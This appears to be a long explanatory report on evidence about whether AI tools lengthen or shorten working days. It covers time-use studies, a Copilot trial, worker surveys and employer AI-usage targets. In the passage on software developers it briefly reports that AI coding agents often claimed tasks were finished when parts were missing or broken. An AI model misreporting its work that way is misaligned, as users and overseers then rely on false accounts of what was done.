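Jiang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that AI lengthens working hours across many occupations. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which a government interviewer asks each person to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. Their main sample had 124,385 people aged 16 to 65. They left out the technology sector to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it.

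Their most relevant test compares 2022 with 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They ranked occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with the work, then checked whether hours rose more in the highly ranked ones. In simplified form, the model is:

*weekly hours = β × exposure × after + personal characteristics + fixed effects*

"Exposure" is the occupation's percentile rank, and "after" is 1 for diaries from 2023 and 0 for diaries from 2022. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between occupations and changes that affected a whole state or industry in a given year. The estimate of β was 0.075, so moving up 50 ranks, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure, is associated with 0.075 × 50 = 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week.

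An extra 3.75 hours a week is 45 minutes a day over five working days. The diaries include work that people do at home in the evening, which most records of working time leave out. People also had to remember only the day before.

But the survey interviews each person only once, so it does not measure how anyone's hours changed. Emory Business' *Artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025), an article from Jiang's business school, wrongly describes people who move to a job with high AI exposure as working 3.5 hours longer. The study compared different people in different years and did not observe anyone changing jobs. The article appeared two months before the December 2025 draft, which gives 3.75 hours.

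The averages include people who did no work on the day of the diary, so part of the increase could come from working on more days. Jiang and colleagues found similar results for the whole period from 2004 to 2023 when they excluded weekends and, in a separate check, absent workers. They don't report these checks for the ChatGPT comparison.

The size of the estimate is also hard to explain by AI use alone. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024, and the share was probably lower in 2023. If the share of AI users in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, and only AI users' hours changed, each user would have had to work 12.5 hours more a week, or two and a half hours more a day, which isn't believable. People who didn't use AI may also have worked longer, perhaps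 because employers expected more from everyone, or something else may have kept these occupations busy in 2023. The estimate could also be too high by chance.

Jiang and colleagues found a smaller link in their longer analysis, which covered 2004 to 2023 and measured exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the text of AI patents. The same step in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 27 minutes a working day. When they compared each occupation only with itself over time, the figure fell to 1.15 hours a week, or 14 minutes a day. So about half of the 2.25-hour difference came from lasting differences between occupations, such as managers having always worked longer than bank tellers.

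Jiang and colleagues also found that, after ChatGPT's release, AI exposure was linked to hours worked only in occupations where people had averaged less than 45 hours a week in 2021. They found no sign that AI added hours for people who were already overworking.

### Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured AI use itself. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly government records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024. This let them check whether AI users' hours had changed after ChatGPT's release, compared with those of non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation.

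They found no effect on recorded hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction, or about 10 minutes of an eight-hour day. There was also no change among people who used chatbots daily or those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations had a statistically significant effect, though the estimates for single occupations were less precise.

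Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces, in case employers had raised their demands on everyone. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use changed by the same amount as at other workplaces, again to within 2%.

Their figures on pay show that a simple comparison of users and non-users can mislead. AI users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users at workplaces without such encouragement, but the records showed that the whole difference existed before ChatGPT. A researcher with data from 2024 alone could easily have concluded that AI raised pay. ActivTrak's comparison of hours has the same weakness. The smallest gap it found, 48 minutes, is about 10.5% of the non-users' day, close to the 9% difference in pay.

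Other surveys also suggest that AI users differed from non-users before they started using AI. In the Korean data, people were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use generative AI for each additional ten hours they worked per week, after controlling for occupation, education and income. Gallup found that American employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*).

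The Danish study's main weakness is that official records may not include all the hours people work. If a salaried lawyer answers email at ten at night, her employer probably won't report any extra time. The study is strong evidence against a large change in paid hours, but much weaker evidence about unpaid evening work. It also can't show whether people spread the same hours over a longer day, which would lengthen the workday span ActivTrak measures.

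### Can both studies be right?

The American and Danish results could both be correct if AI mainly added unpaid work, which people enter in diaries but employers leave out of records. AI might also affect hours differently in the two countries.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that their 11 exposed occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours worked in Denmark before and after ChatGPT. In the American study, moving from low to high exposure was associated with an increase of about 10% in hours. If hours in the Danish occupations had risen by 10% relative to the rest of the economy, their share would have grown to about 21.6%. The share didn't grow, but it also depends on how many people work in each occupation and excludes unpaid hours.

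The Danish study deserves more weight on whether using AI changes a person's own hours, because it measured use instead of exposure and followed the same people over time. The American study is more useful for judging whether unpaid work has grown, but its largest estimate is hard to reconcile with how few people used AI in 2023.

### What did the Copilot trial record?

The Danish study can't rule out every difference between people who chose to use AI and those who didn't. The randomised trial by Dillon and colleagues avoided this problem. It also used Microsoft's software logs of when participants opened emails, attended video meetings and worked on documents, rather than their own estimates of the time they had saved.

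The table gives the effects in time per week. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Activity | Average before the trial | Effect of being offered Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11 h 39 min | −77 min | −3 h 34 min |
| Email outside working hours | 2 h 11 min | −18 min | −50 min |
| Video meetings | 5 h 13 min | +5 min | +11 min |
| Microsoft Word | 1 h 38 min | +7 min | +14 min |

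Both reductions in email time were statistically significant. The changes in meetings and Word were too small to distinguish from zero. The Word figures cover only people who had already used Word regularly.

People with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did roughly the same amount of email work in less time. It is unclear how they used the time they saved. Little of it went to meetings or Word, and the trial did not measure total working hours. They may have worked in other programs, talked to colleagues or finished earlier.

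*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the trial, suggests why meetings didn't shrink. If automatic transcripts and summaries make meetings more useful, people may do more of their work in them, for example by holding more brainstorming sessions. Ending a meeting early also requires everyone to agree, while people can change how they handle email on their own.

Regular users also gained about four hours a week of "concentration time", which the trial defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. This doesn't necessarily contradict ActivTrak's finding that heavy AI users have shorter focus sessions, because a person could switch between Excel and a browser 20 times in such a block without interrupting it. People who spend less time on email will also tend to have more of these blocks, whether or not they concentrate better.

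In a later version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report results from the second half of the six-month trial, when people had had time to learn the tool. The 80% of the Copilot group who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, or 24 minutes a working day, and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no other change in the amount or type of work people did.

### How much time do people say AI saves?

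In the 2026 survey by Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University, a third of American workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, or 12 minutes a working day. More than half did not use AI regularly for work.

Only 9% of workers reported saving eight hours or more a week, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Eight hours a week is 96 minutes a working day, which is more than the biggest increase in ActivTrak's study.

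The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the average time saved. The top 8% of workers accounted for half of the hours saved, and must each have saved at least eight hours a week. Spread over all workers, their savings come to at least 0.64 hours a week per worker, so total savings are at least 1.28 hours per worker. Only the 45% of workers who use AI at least monthly can have contributed to that total, so AI users saved an average of at least 2.8 hours a week, or 34 minutes a working day.

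Lazer and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population, but they recruited people through an online panel instead of drawing a random sample. People who answer surveys online may be more comfortable with AI than others of the same age and education.

Zoom and the polling company Morning Consult found higher figures in a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers, according to Royle. Among those who used AI, 76% said they saved at least 30 minutes a day and 43% said an hour or more. Zoom sells meeting software with AI features, so it benefits if people believe these features save time.

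In the Northeastern survey, about 73% of AI users reported saving at least an hour a week. Zoom's headline result was nearly the same share, but for savings of at least 30 minutes a day, or two and a half hours over a five-day week. Zoom's focus on knowledge workers probably explains some of the difference, since workers in information and technology were much more likely than others to report savings in the Northeastern survey.

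Another vendor-linked figure comes from a 2025 report by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti, which Hamilton describes in *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*. Based on a survey of nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives, the report put the average saving at 7.5 hours a week, or 90 minutes a working day. That matches the number in ActivTrak's headline but doesn't support its finding, because it refers to time that people said they saved, not time they added.

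When Gallup asked about particular activities, frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). This fits the Copilot trial, in which people saved time on work they did alone but spent as long in meetings. Most of Gallup's frequent users also reported no change in mental effort.

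### Why might these answers be wrong?

People who report how much time AI saved them have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. An accountant who gets a draft letter from ChatGPT in one minute may remember that she used to spend 20 minutes writing one, but forget the ten minutes she spent correcting the draft.

People may also report what AI saves them on a good day rather than on average. If someone saves an hour on each of the two days a week when she uses AI, her average is 24 minutes a working day, but she might tell a survey that AI saves her "an hour a day". The Danish researchers tried to prevent this by asking how much time people saved on days when they used chatbots and combining it with how often they used them, as The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages* explains. *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025),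 an earlier version of their paper, reports an average saving of 3%. In an eight-hour day, that is about 14 minutes.

The Decoder also points out that workers might misreport how much time AI saves them because they fear consequences at work. An employee may hide that AI saves her an hour a day because she worries that her manager will give her more to do. Someone whose employer has invested heavily in AI may exaggerate the time saved.

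*Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers did not agree with their bosses about AI's effect on the length of the day. This may be because managers have more tasks that AI can take over, or more freedom to leave when they finish.

Survey results also differ on what people do with the time they save. Royle writes that workers are using it for gym classes and proper lunch breaks, but one of the article's main figures is that 80% of AI users said they *would* use the time for a real break. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. If most people behave like the Danish workers, AI could save them a lot of time on individual tasks without changing their hours.

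Humlum and Vestergaard say workers may overestimate AI's benefits, and cite an experiment with experienced software developers. But they doubt that exaggeration explains all of their results, because nearly 98% of the chatbot users in their survey said AI had not affected their pay, which suggests that users don't exaggerate every benefit.

### Does any independent estimate come near 90 minutes?

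The table converts the main results to minutes per working day, assuming a five-day week and, for percentages, an eight-hour day.

| Source | What it measured | Minutes per working day |
|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, October 2026 | Workday span of AI users compared with non-users | 48 to 90 more |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Hours worked in more exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones | 45 more |
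| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Developers' span before and after adopting AI | About 40 more |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2004–2023 | Hours worked as an occupation's own exposure rose | 14 more |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | AI users' recorded hours | No effect, within about 10 |
| Dillon and colleagues | Email time of people offered Copilot | 15 fewer |
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | Time that Korean AI users said they saved | 18 saved |
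| Lazer and colleagues | Time that American AI users said they saved | At least 34 saved |

None of the independent estimates of added time is close to 90 minutes. Two are near the bottom of ActivTrak's range, but the 40-minute estimate for software developers comes from a paper that warns its measures overstate any change in hours, and the 45-minute estimate is too large to be a plausible effect of AI use in 2023.

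Jiang and colleagues' estimate implies a difference of about 90 minutes a day only between the most and least exposed occupations in the whole economy. Those occupations are 99 percentile ranks apart, which gives 7.4 hours a week, or 89 minutes a working day. ActivTrak studied only knowledge workers, most of whom probably have jobs that are fairly exposed to AI. Between the 60th and 90th percentiles of exposure, the same estimate gives a difference of 27 minutes a day.

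Most of these studies measured hours of work, so the fairest comparison is with productive time, which was 17 minutes longer for AI users in ActivTrak's July data. This difference is much closer to the independent estimates, though still above the limit in the Danish study, and selection could explain some or all of it.

### What has changed since 2024?

The best studies of hours cover an early period of generative AI. The diaries that Jiang and colleagues studied end in 2023, the Copilot trial finished in October 2024, and the Danish records end in December 2024. In the last two months of the Copilot trial, only about 37% of people with Copilot used it in a given week. All of this data predates AI agents that can finish a day's programming work.

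More recent surveys have reported larger time savings from AI. Savings averaged about 14 minutes a day among Danish workers in 2024, 18 minutes among Korean AI users in 2025, and at least 34 minutes among American AI users in 2026. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to the trend. But the tools have become much more capable, so they probably do save people more time than before.

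The effect on hours is harder to determine, because bigger time savings could let people stop work earlier or let employers add tasks. The finding of no effect in Denmark in 2024 therefore doesn't show how AI affected working days in 2026, when ActivTrak collected its data. The Danish records are updated continuously, so Humlum and Vestergaard could repeat their comparison for 2025 and 2026 with the same workers.

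## If AI speeds up tasks, why might working days still get longer?

AI can speed up each task and still lengthen the working day if people take on enough extra tasks or spend long enough checking the results. Researchers have seen both happen, and many workers report that their employers now expect more of them. It is much less clear that these changes add up to the 48 to 90 minutes in ActivTrak's study, partly because many people use the time they save to finish early.

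### The break-even point

Suppose an analyst writes ten reports a week at an hour each, and AI cuts the time per report by 30%, to 42 minutes. If she now writes 15 reports a week, they take 10 hours 30 minutes, half an hour longer than before. She saves time overall only if the number of reports grows by less than about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

Checking the AI's work lowers the break-even point. If *s* is the share of the original time that AI saves and *c* is the checking time as a share of the original time, then:

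*break-even number of tasks = original number ÷ (1 − s + c)*

| Checking time per report | Total time per report | Growth in reports at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 minutes | 43% |
| 6 minutes | 48 minutes | 25% |
| 12 minutes | 54 minutes | 11% |
| 18 minutes | 60 minutes | 0% |

If checking takes more than 18 minutes, she works longer even if she writes no extra reports. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they were faster. That trial dates from early 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

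Most jobs also include work that AI doesn't speed up, so the saving over a whole week is smaller than 30%. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of American workers who had used AI on the job in the previous week said it saved them one to two hours. An hour and a half is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and two extra 45-minute tasks would use it up.

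Producing ActivTrak's 48-minute gap would take far more extra work. If the analyst spends two hours a day on tasks that AI speeds up by 30%, she would have to do twice as many of them to lengthen her day by that much. She would have to do 63% more of these tasks to add 17 minutes, the difference in productive time in ActivTrak's July data.

### Taking on more kinds of work

The most detailed evidence that AI leads people to take on extra work comes from an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there, conducted the study. Harvard Business Review featured the research, and Ye described it in an interview with Laura Counts of the Haas School.

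The study was an ethnography, a method in which the researcher spends a long time among the people being studied. Ye was regularly at the company, attending meetings and watching how employees structured their days, moved between tasks and used AI tools. In more than 40 interviews across departments, Ye asked people what they now attempted that they wouldn't have tried before, how they divided their time and how they felt at the end of the day. The researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would add to people's work.

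The researchers found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". Some of the new tasks would previously have gone to a colleague, and others might not have been attempted at all. People sent prompts to AI tools during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also multitasked more, leaving AI running in the background while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings.

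These habits would affect ActivTrak's measures differently. A prompt at lunch adds to a person's work without lengthening her workday span. A single prompt late in the evening can add hours to the span, as the accountant's email did in the earlier example.

Ye was most surprised that people described momentum and new abilities when talking about prompting and experimenting with AI, but some felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work overall. Ye suggests that companies protect time for concentration, deal with non-urgent AI output in batches, and pause before big decisions to consider a counterargument.

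The study is good evidence that AI can expand people's work, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens or how many hours it adds. It covers one small technology company where staff had broad access to AI. Ye describes no comparison group, so some jobs might have expanded anyway, as they often do at small companies. The research was also still in progress when these results were described.

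Larger surveys are consistent with the finding, though they are less direct. The staffing company Adecco surveyed 37,500 workers in 31 countries, and more than three-quarters said AI enabled them to do tasks they couldn't do before, according to BetaNews' *AI delivers time gains but people are still key to productivity*. The survey doesn't show how much of this new work they did. At the software company JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues found that in 89% of technical staff's evaluations of a coding agent, the staff had used it that week for work other than coding, such as analysis, research or planning. But engineers did this kind of work before AI, so the agents may simply have been helping with their existing jobs.

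### Higher expectations

Employers may also ask for more once they know that staff have AI. In Hubstaff's October poll, conducted by Pollfish, 79% of respondents used AI for work. EconoTimes reports that 46% of these AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using it, while only 5% said they were expected to handle less.

But the poll doesn't show that these people worked longer. Someone who saves five hours a week and receives three hours of extra work can still go home earlier. When Hubstaff asked what people did with the time they saved, 39% said they finished work earlier, 26% did additional tasks and 15% said little had changed. It is therefore odd that Hubstaff's own press release, *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026), describes the saved time as "not turning into" relief for employees. Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, complains that most organisations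 aren't turning the time into capacity, but the company sells time-tracking software and may have a commercial interest in emphasising this.

The results are unweighted, so they may not represent American office workers as a whole. The poll also relies on workers' impressions of why expectations rose. A manager whose team has just lost two people will probably ask the others to do more, whether or not the team uses AI.

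Mauch's explanation for AI users' long days, that "if we get some, we want more", is also about expectations. This is her interpretation. ActivTrak didn't measure expectations, since its software doesn't record what managers ask for. It is also unclear whether "we" means employers, who would be demanding the extra hours, or workers, who may be choosing them.

Ye thinks that extra effort can become the normal standard when employees do more because AI makes it easy and their managers get used to the higher output. In the earlier example, the analyst might start writing 14 reports a week because she enjoys the new tool. If her manager then treats 14 as normal and asks for 16, she will spend 11 hours 12 minutes a week on reports, up from the original ten hours.

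The company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* raised its expectations much more openly. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) completed by each engineer. The company roughly reached the goal in ten months. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, so developers mostly met the higher target by producing more each day. The 40-minute increase in their recorded span suggests that their days may also have become longer.

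### Checking and correcting AI output

AI often produces a draft quickly, but someone still has to find the mistakes. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* calls this kind of work "botsitting", which includes giving AI missing context, checking its output, rerunning prompts and fixing wrong answers. Workers reported spending 6.4 hours on it and saving 11 hours through AI each week. Glean, which sells AI software to companies, and researchers from three universities surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, according to Eberly's *The AI Cleanup Crew Is Getting Tired*.

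Even on these figures, checking alone wouldn't lengthen the day. If the 11 hours don't already allow for botsitting, it would use up 58% of them, but workers would still save 4.6 hours a week, or 55 minutes a working day. The same proportion would cut the analyst's 30% saving to about 13%, and she would use up the rest by writing 14% more reports.

The reported hours look too high. Botsitting took up 37% of the time people spent on AI, which implies about 17 hours of AI work a week, or nearly three and a half hours a day. ActivTrak's threshold for a heavy user is 45 minutes a day. Some of the extra time is real, because people often correct AI drafts in Word or Excel, where ActivTrak wouldn't count the time as AI use. But people may also have overestimated their hours.

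A survey by the research group Epoch AI suggests that heavy correction is less common. Workers used 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor revisions, and made more extensive revisions to 27%. But careful reading takes time even when nothing needs changing, so the amount of editing is only a rough guide to the time spent checking.

Academic research on software developers shows that AI can reduce their workload and still leave them with demanding work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use AI coding agents, 83% said the agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported this reduction but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. About four in ten often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

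Checking can also fall on someone other than the person who used AI. A developer in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) complained that colleagues saved time by generating code and documents that others then spent far longer reviewing and correcting. According to Scientific American, the Berkeley researchers also saw engineers helping co-workers whose AI-written software was incomplete.

AI can save one person time but add more than that to colleagues' work. If a manager uses ChatGPT to write a memo in 20 minutes instead of 50, she saves half an hour. But if four colleagues each need an extra ten minutes to understand it, the team loses ten minutes. If those colleagues don't use AI, the extra time would lengthen non-users' days, which could make AI look better in ActivTrak's comparison.

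In the Hubstaff poll, 53% of AI users said that at least once a month colleagues sent them AI output that needed major fixes, and 45% said they spent an hour or more a week checking or repairing it, according to EconoTimes. If both figures are right, about 85% of those who received such work at least monthly spent an hour or more a week on it. That seems high, and some may have counted ordinary reviewing.

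People who have more work to check don't always work longer days. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that pull requests per reviewer doubled at the company it studied, but the company also automated much of the reviewing, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reviewers may have kept up partly by checking less carefully, though the study found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo.

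### Work that is hard to stop

Some people work late with AI because they don't want to stop. In Every's *AI Was Supposed to Free My Time. It Consumed It* (2026), a writer describes setting aside a Friday afternoon to configure an AI assistant. Twelve hours later, the writer had used it to rewrite two essays, rebuild the writer's website and add features to an app. The writer tried to sleep at about 1 a.m. but was soon back at the desk.

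The software developer Steve Yegge, who believes AI can make programmers ten times as productive, told LeadDev that AI tools "can woo you into staying at your computer longer than you should". LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026) compares the experience to gambling, because the rewards are unpredictable and there is no natural stopping point. An engineer whose last three prompts failed to fix a bug may feel the fourth could work, and trying it takes only a few seconds.

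Agents could add to this problem because they keep working when their users stop. If an engineer gives an agent a task at 5:30 that she expects to take an hour, she may wait for it or log on again after dinner to check the result. Agents can also save time if she does something else while they run. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found that developers often did this, which made it hard for some to report how long each task took.

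These first-hand accounts come from enthusiasts who write about technology, so they are a poor guide to what most office workers do. There is some broader evidence for developers. LeadDev reports that the analytics firm Multitudes tracked more than 500 developers and found a 19.6% rise in code submitted outside normal hours among those using AI. This doesn't show that work shifted towards the evening, because the code they submitted during the day may have risen just as much. The increase in the off-hours share from 7% to 11% in the study of the doubling target is better evidence, because a general rise in output wouldn't change the share.

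### Newport's comparison with email

Cal Newport, who wrote *Deep Work*, argues that office technology has often made people busier without helping them produce more of the work that matters most. He says this happened with office computers, email, mobile computing and video calls, even though people expected each to speed up tedious tasks and leave more time for leisure or concentrated work.

Email is Newport's most detailed example. It was clearly more efficient than fax machines and voicemail, but messages were so easy to send that people began exchanging them all day. If a message takes two minutes instead of ten, people save time only until they handle five times as many. Newport fears that AI is also leading people to do more small tasks, such as drafting memos and slides that are often too sloppy to be useful.

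The comparison with email works best when AI produces something that other people have to read, because the sender saves time but the recipients do much of the work. It works less well when an accountant asks ChatGPT to explain a formula, because nobody else has to respond. Unlike email, AI can also read, summarise and answer messages, so it could remove some of the work that email created.

Newport's evidence that the pattern is repeating is fairly weak. He relies on ActivTrak's figures from March, in which the increases in email, chat and business software are too large to describe people's average days. Of the results he quotes, only the 9% fall in focus time is compared with non-users. He is tentative about the cause and presents the parallel as a worry rather than a finding.

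A software developer who commented on the article reported still working roughly the same hours, because the employer expected it, even though tasks that used to take a week now took an hour. The developer found the work easier but the constant switching stressful.

### Time off and longer days by choice

Many people use the time they save for themselves. In the Hubstaff poll, more people said they finished earlier than said they did extra tasks. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) describes Zoom's finding that people use saved time for errands and exercise during the day. If they then finish later, their workday span grows even though they have worked no more.

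A longer working day isn't necessarily worse. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG, two-thirds of regular AI users reported higher job satisfaction, though 41% also reported a greater mental load. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% of developers said agents made coding more enjoyable. Presumably, some of the people who spend their evenings working with AI enjoy it.

AI could also make extra hours more profitable. A freelance translator who charges by the page and finishes each page in 30% less time earns about 43% more per hour. She might work longer because each extra hour earns her more, or stop earlier because she reaches her usual income sooner. A salaried employee gets no automatic rise for working faster, and in the Danish study nearly all chatbot users said AI had not affected their pay. So there is much better evidence that people enjoy working with AI than that it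 raises their pay.

The employees in the Berkeley study chose much of their extra work and found it exciting, but some still ended up feeling stretched.

### What could ActivTrak's data detect?

If the Lab followed the same people before and after they started using AI, ActivTrak's software could detect some of these changes, but not the reasons for them.

| Possible reason for a longer day | What activity data could show | What they would miss |
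|---|---|---|
| More kinds of work | New types of program, such as a designer opening a code editor | New tasks in the same programs |
| Higher expectations | More productive time | What the manager asked for |
| Checking one's own AI output | More time in documents after AI sessions | Whether the person was checking or writing |
| Fixing colleagues' AI output | More time in documents or code | Who or what produced the original |
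| Work that is hard to stop | AI sessions late in the evening | Prompts on a personal phone, and whether the person wanted to be working |
| Time off during the day | A long gap followed by a late finish | Whether the person was at the gym or in an offline meeting |

Comparing workday span with productive time would narrow down the possible explanations. If people mainly took on more tasks, both should rise by similar amounts. If they worked through lunch, productive time would rise but the span would stay the same. If they sent occasional prompts in the evening, the span would rise much more than productive time.

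The available figures look most like the last of these, with at least 48 extra minutes of span in October and 17 extra minutes of productive time in July. But the two figures come from different samples, and part-time staff among the non-users could produce a similar pattern.

Heavy AI users and non-users have nearly equal after-hours shares, which gives little support to the idea that heavy users can't stop working, unless inaccurate schedules obscure a difference.

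## Should employers set targets for how much their staff use AI?

A modest target can get people to try an AI tool they would otherwise ignore, but a demanding one leads many to pad their usage figures. The best evidence for both effects comes from a Chinese company that threatened to fine staff for using AI too little. Rankings of employees by AI use have a worse record, and Amazon and Meta shut theirs down in the same week of May 2026.

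Mauch drew on the October study to argue against usage targets, which are goals for how often or how much staff use AI. Sugue quotes her as saying that "the goal can't simply be AI usage" and that leaders should treat AI use as a means to measurable gains in productivity, efficiency and business performance. If a manager's goal is for everyone to open Copilot every day, staff can meet it without their work getting any better or faster.

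The study gives Mauch's advice little support. ActivTrak didn't measure output, so heavy AI users may have achieved much more in their longer days or almost nothing extra. The advice would be just as sensible if AI users had worked shorter days. Employers that have set usage targets provide better evidence.

### What have employers asked for?

Amazon's efforts are the best documented. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, emailed all staff that people who embraced AI would be "well-positioned to have high impact", according to Fortune (2025). He also wrote that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce. Employees who worried about their jobs therefore had a reason to look like keen users, whether or not the tools helped them.

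Amazon also wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Early in 2026 it began tracking how many tokens they used, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word, that an AI model reads or writes. An internal leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers.

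A ranking can distort people's behaviour even without an official reward. Some Amazon employees gave AI agents pointless tasks to move up the rankings, even though the company said usage statistics wouldn't count in performance evaluations. This is a form of "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI use for its own sake. Tom's Hardware reported that several employees believed managers were watching the figures anyway. Amazon later said Kirorank was a test version that it had never formally approved (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

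Amazon closed Kirorank on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. HR Brew reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". The company adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which counts the AI-assisted code that engineers release.

On 27 October, two days before ActivTrak published its study, Amazon sent a memo to its software engineers and their managers. In it, Terk Terkowitz, a vice president, called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warned that making them targets could raise costs, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Terkowitz asked engineers whose work doesn't benefit from AI to document why, calling this "a finding, not a failing".

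But Amazon kept the measures. Terkowitz wrote that they still "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and that engineers could reasonably use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. Managers were to find out why the lowest users made so little use of AI, and whether the highest users delivered more. Many engineers will probably assume that the figures count in formal reviews or promotions, though, as Tilo points out, Amazon didn't say whether they do.

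The correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because strong teams may adopt AI first and might have delivered more than other teams even without it. The same selection effect complicates ActivTrak's comparison. Amazon also described teams that weren't adopting AI "or increasing output metrics" as falling behind. This is partly circular, because a team whose output isn't growing will seem to be falling behind whether or not it uses AI.

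Other technology companies encouraged heavy use more openly. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded it, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that many AI models run on, so it benefits when companies use more AI.

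The enthusiasm didn't last. Meta closed "Claudenomics", a leaderboard that had tracked 85,000 employees. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their staff's AI use by mid-June. *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft had brought in its own token limits. Caps save money, but they can block useful work as well as waste. An engineer who reaches her limit on the 20th of the month has to stop using AI, even if she is in the middle of fixing a serious bug.

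Some employers have made AI part of staff appraisals, a trend Tilo (2026) described in July in *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work*. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for the time it saves them, according to Stoller (2026) in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. In November, Royle (2026) reported in *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI* that Remote's chief executive had told all staff to take a five-hour AI course or miss expectations in their performance review. Remote's rule is a training target that takes each person five hours at most, and nobody gains by doing more.

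### Why set a target at all?

The best argument for a target is that many people won't try a useful tool unless someone makes them. They may prefer their existing routines, or fear that showing what AI can do will put their jobs at risk. AI tools also take practice. A busy accountant whose first few attempts go badly may give up before the tool saves her any time, and a target could make her persist.

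The Chinese medical device company in *When Less Is More* had this problem. In March 2025 it gave about 5,000 sales, research, technical and administrative staff an AI assistant that could search its internal documents and customer records. With the assistant, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, but only 14.8% of staff tried it in the first month.

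On 31 March the company began requiring 200 queries a month from each of them. People who fell short received a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing the target. The share of staff who had tried the assistant reached 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June.

The requirement probably caused most of this increase, because so many people started using the assistant right after it took effect. But the company introduced the requirement everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and some people would have tried the assistant anyway. About 41% still hadn't used the assistant after three months. Either some managers didn't enforce the fine or many employees didn't think it was worth avoiding.

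ABC News reported that the software developer Hassan El Mghari told the Associated Press that companies should teach staff to use AI and then let them use it as much as they need. The Chinese company's first month shows the risk of letting staff decide how much to use AI, though a month is a short trial.

There is much less evidence that a quota makes people skilled. When the company later halved its target, staff wrote clearer prompts on average, which would be surprising if people learned mainly by sending more queries. But the average would also rise if staff just stopped sending carelessly written prompts, so the result doesn't show that practice is useless.

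Targets also appeal to managers because AI use is easy to count. Software can log a lawyer's prompts and a designer's prompts in the same way, but their finished work can't be measured in a common unit. An employer that pays for thousands of licences has good reason to check whether anyone uses them, but it can do that without setting a target.

### How people fill a quota

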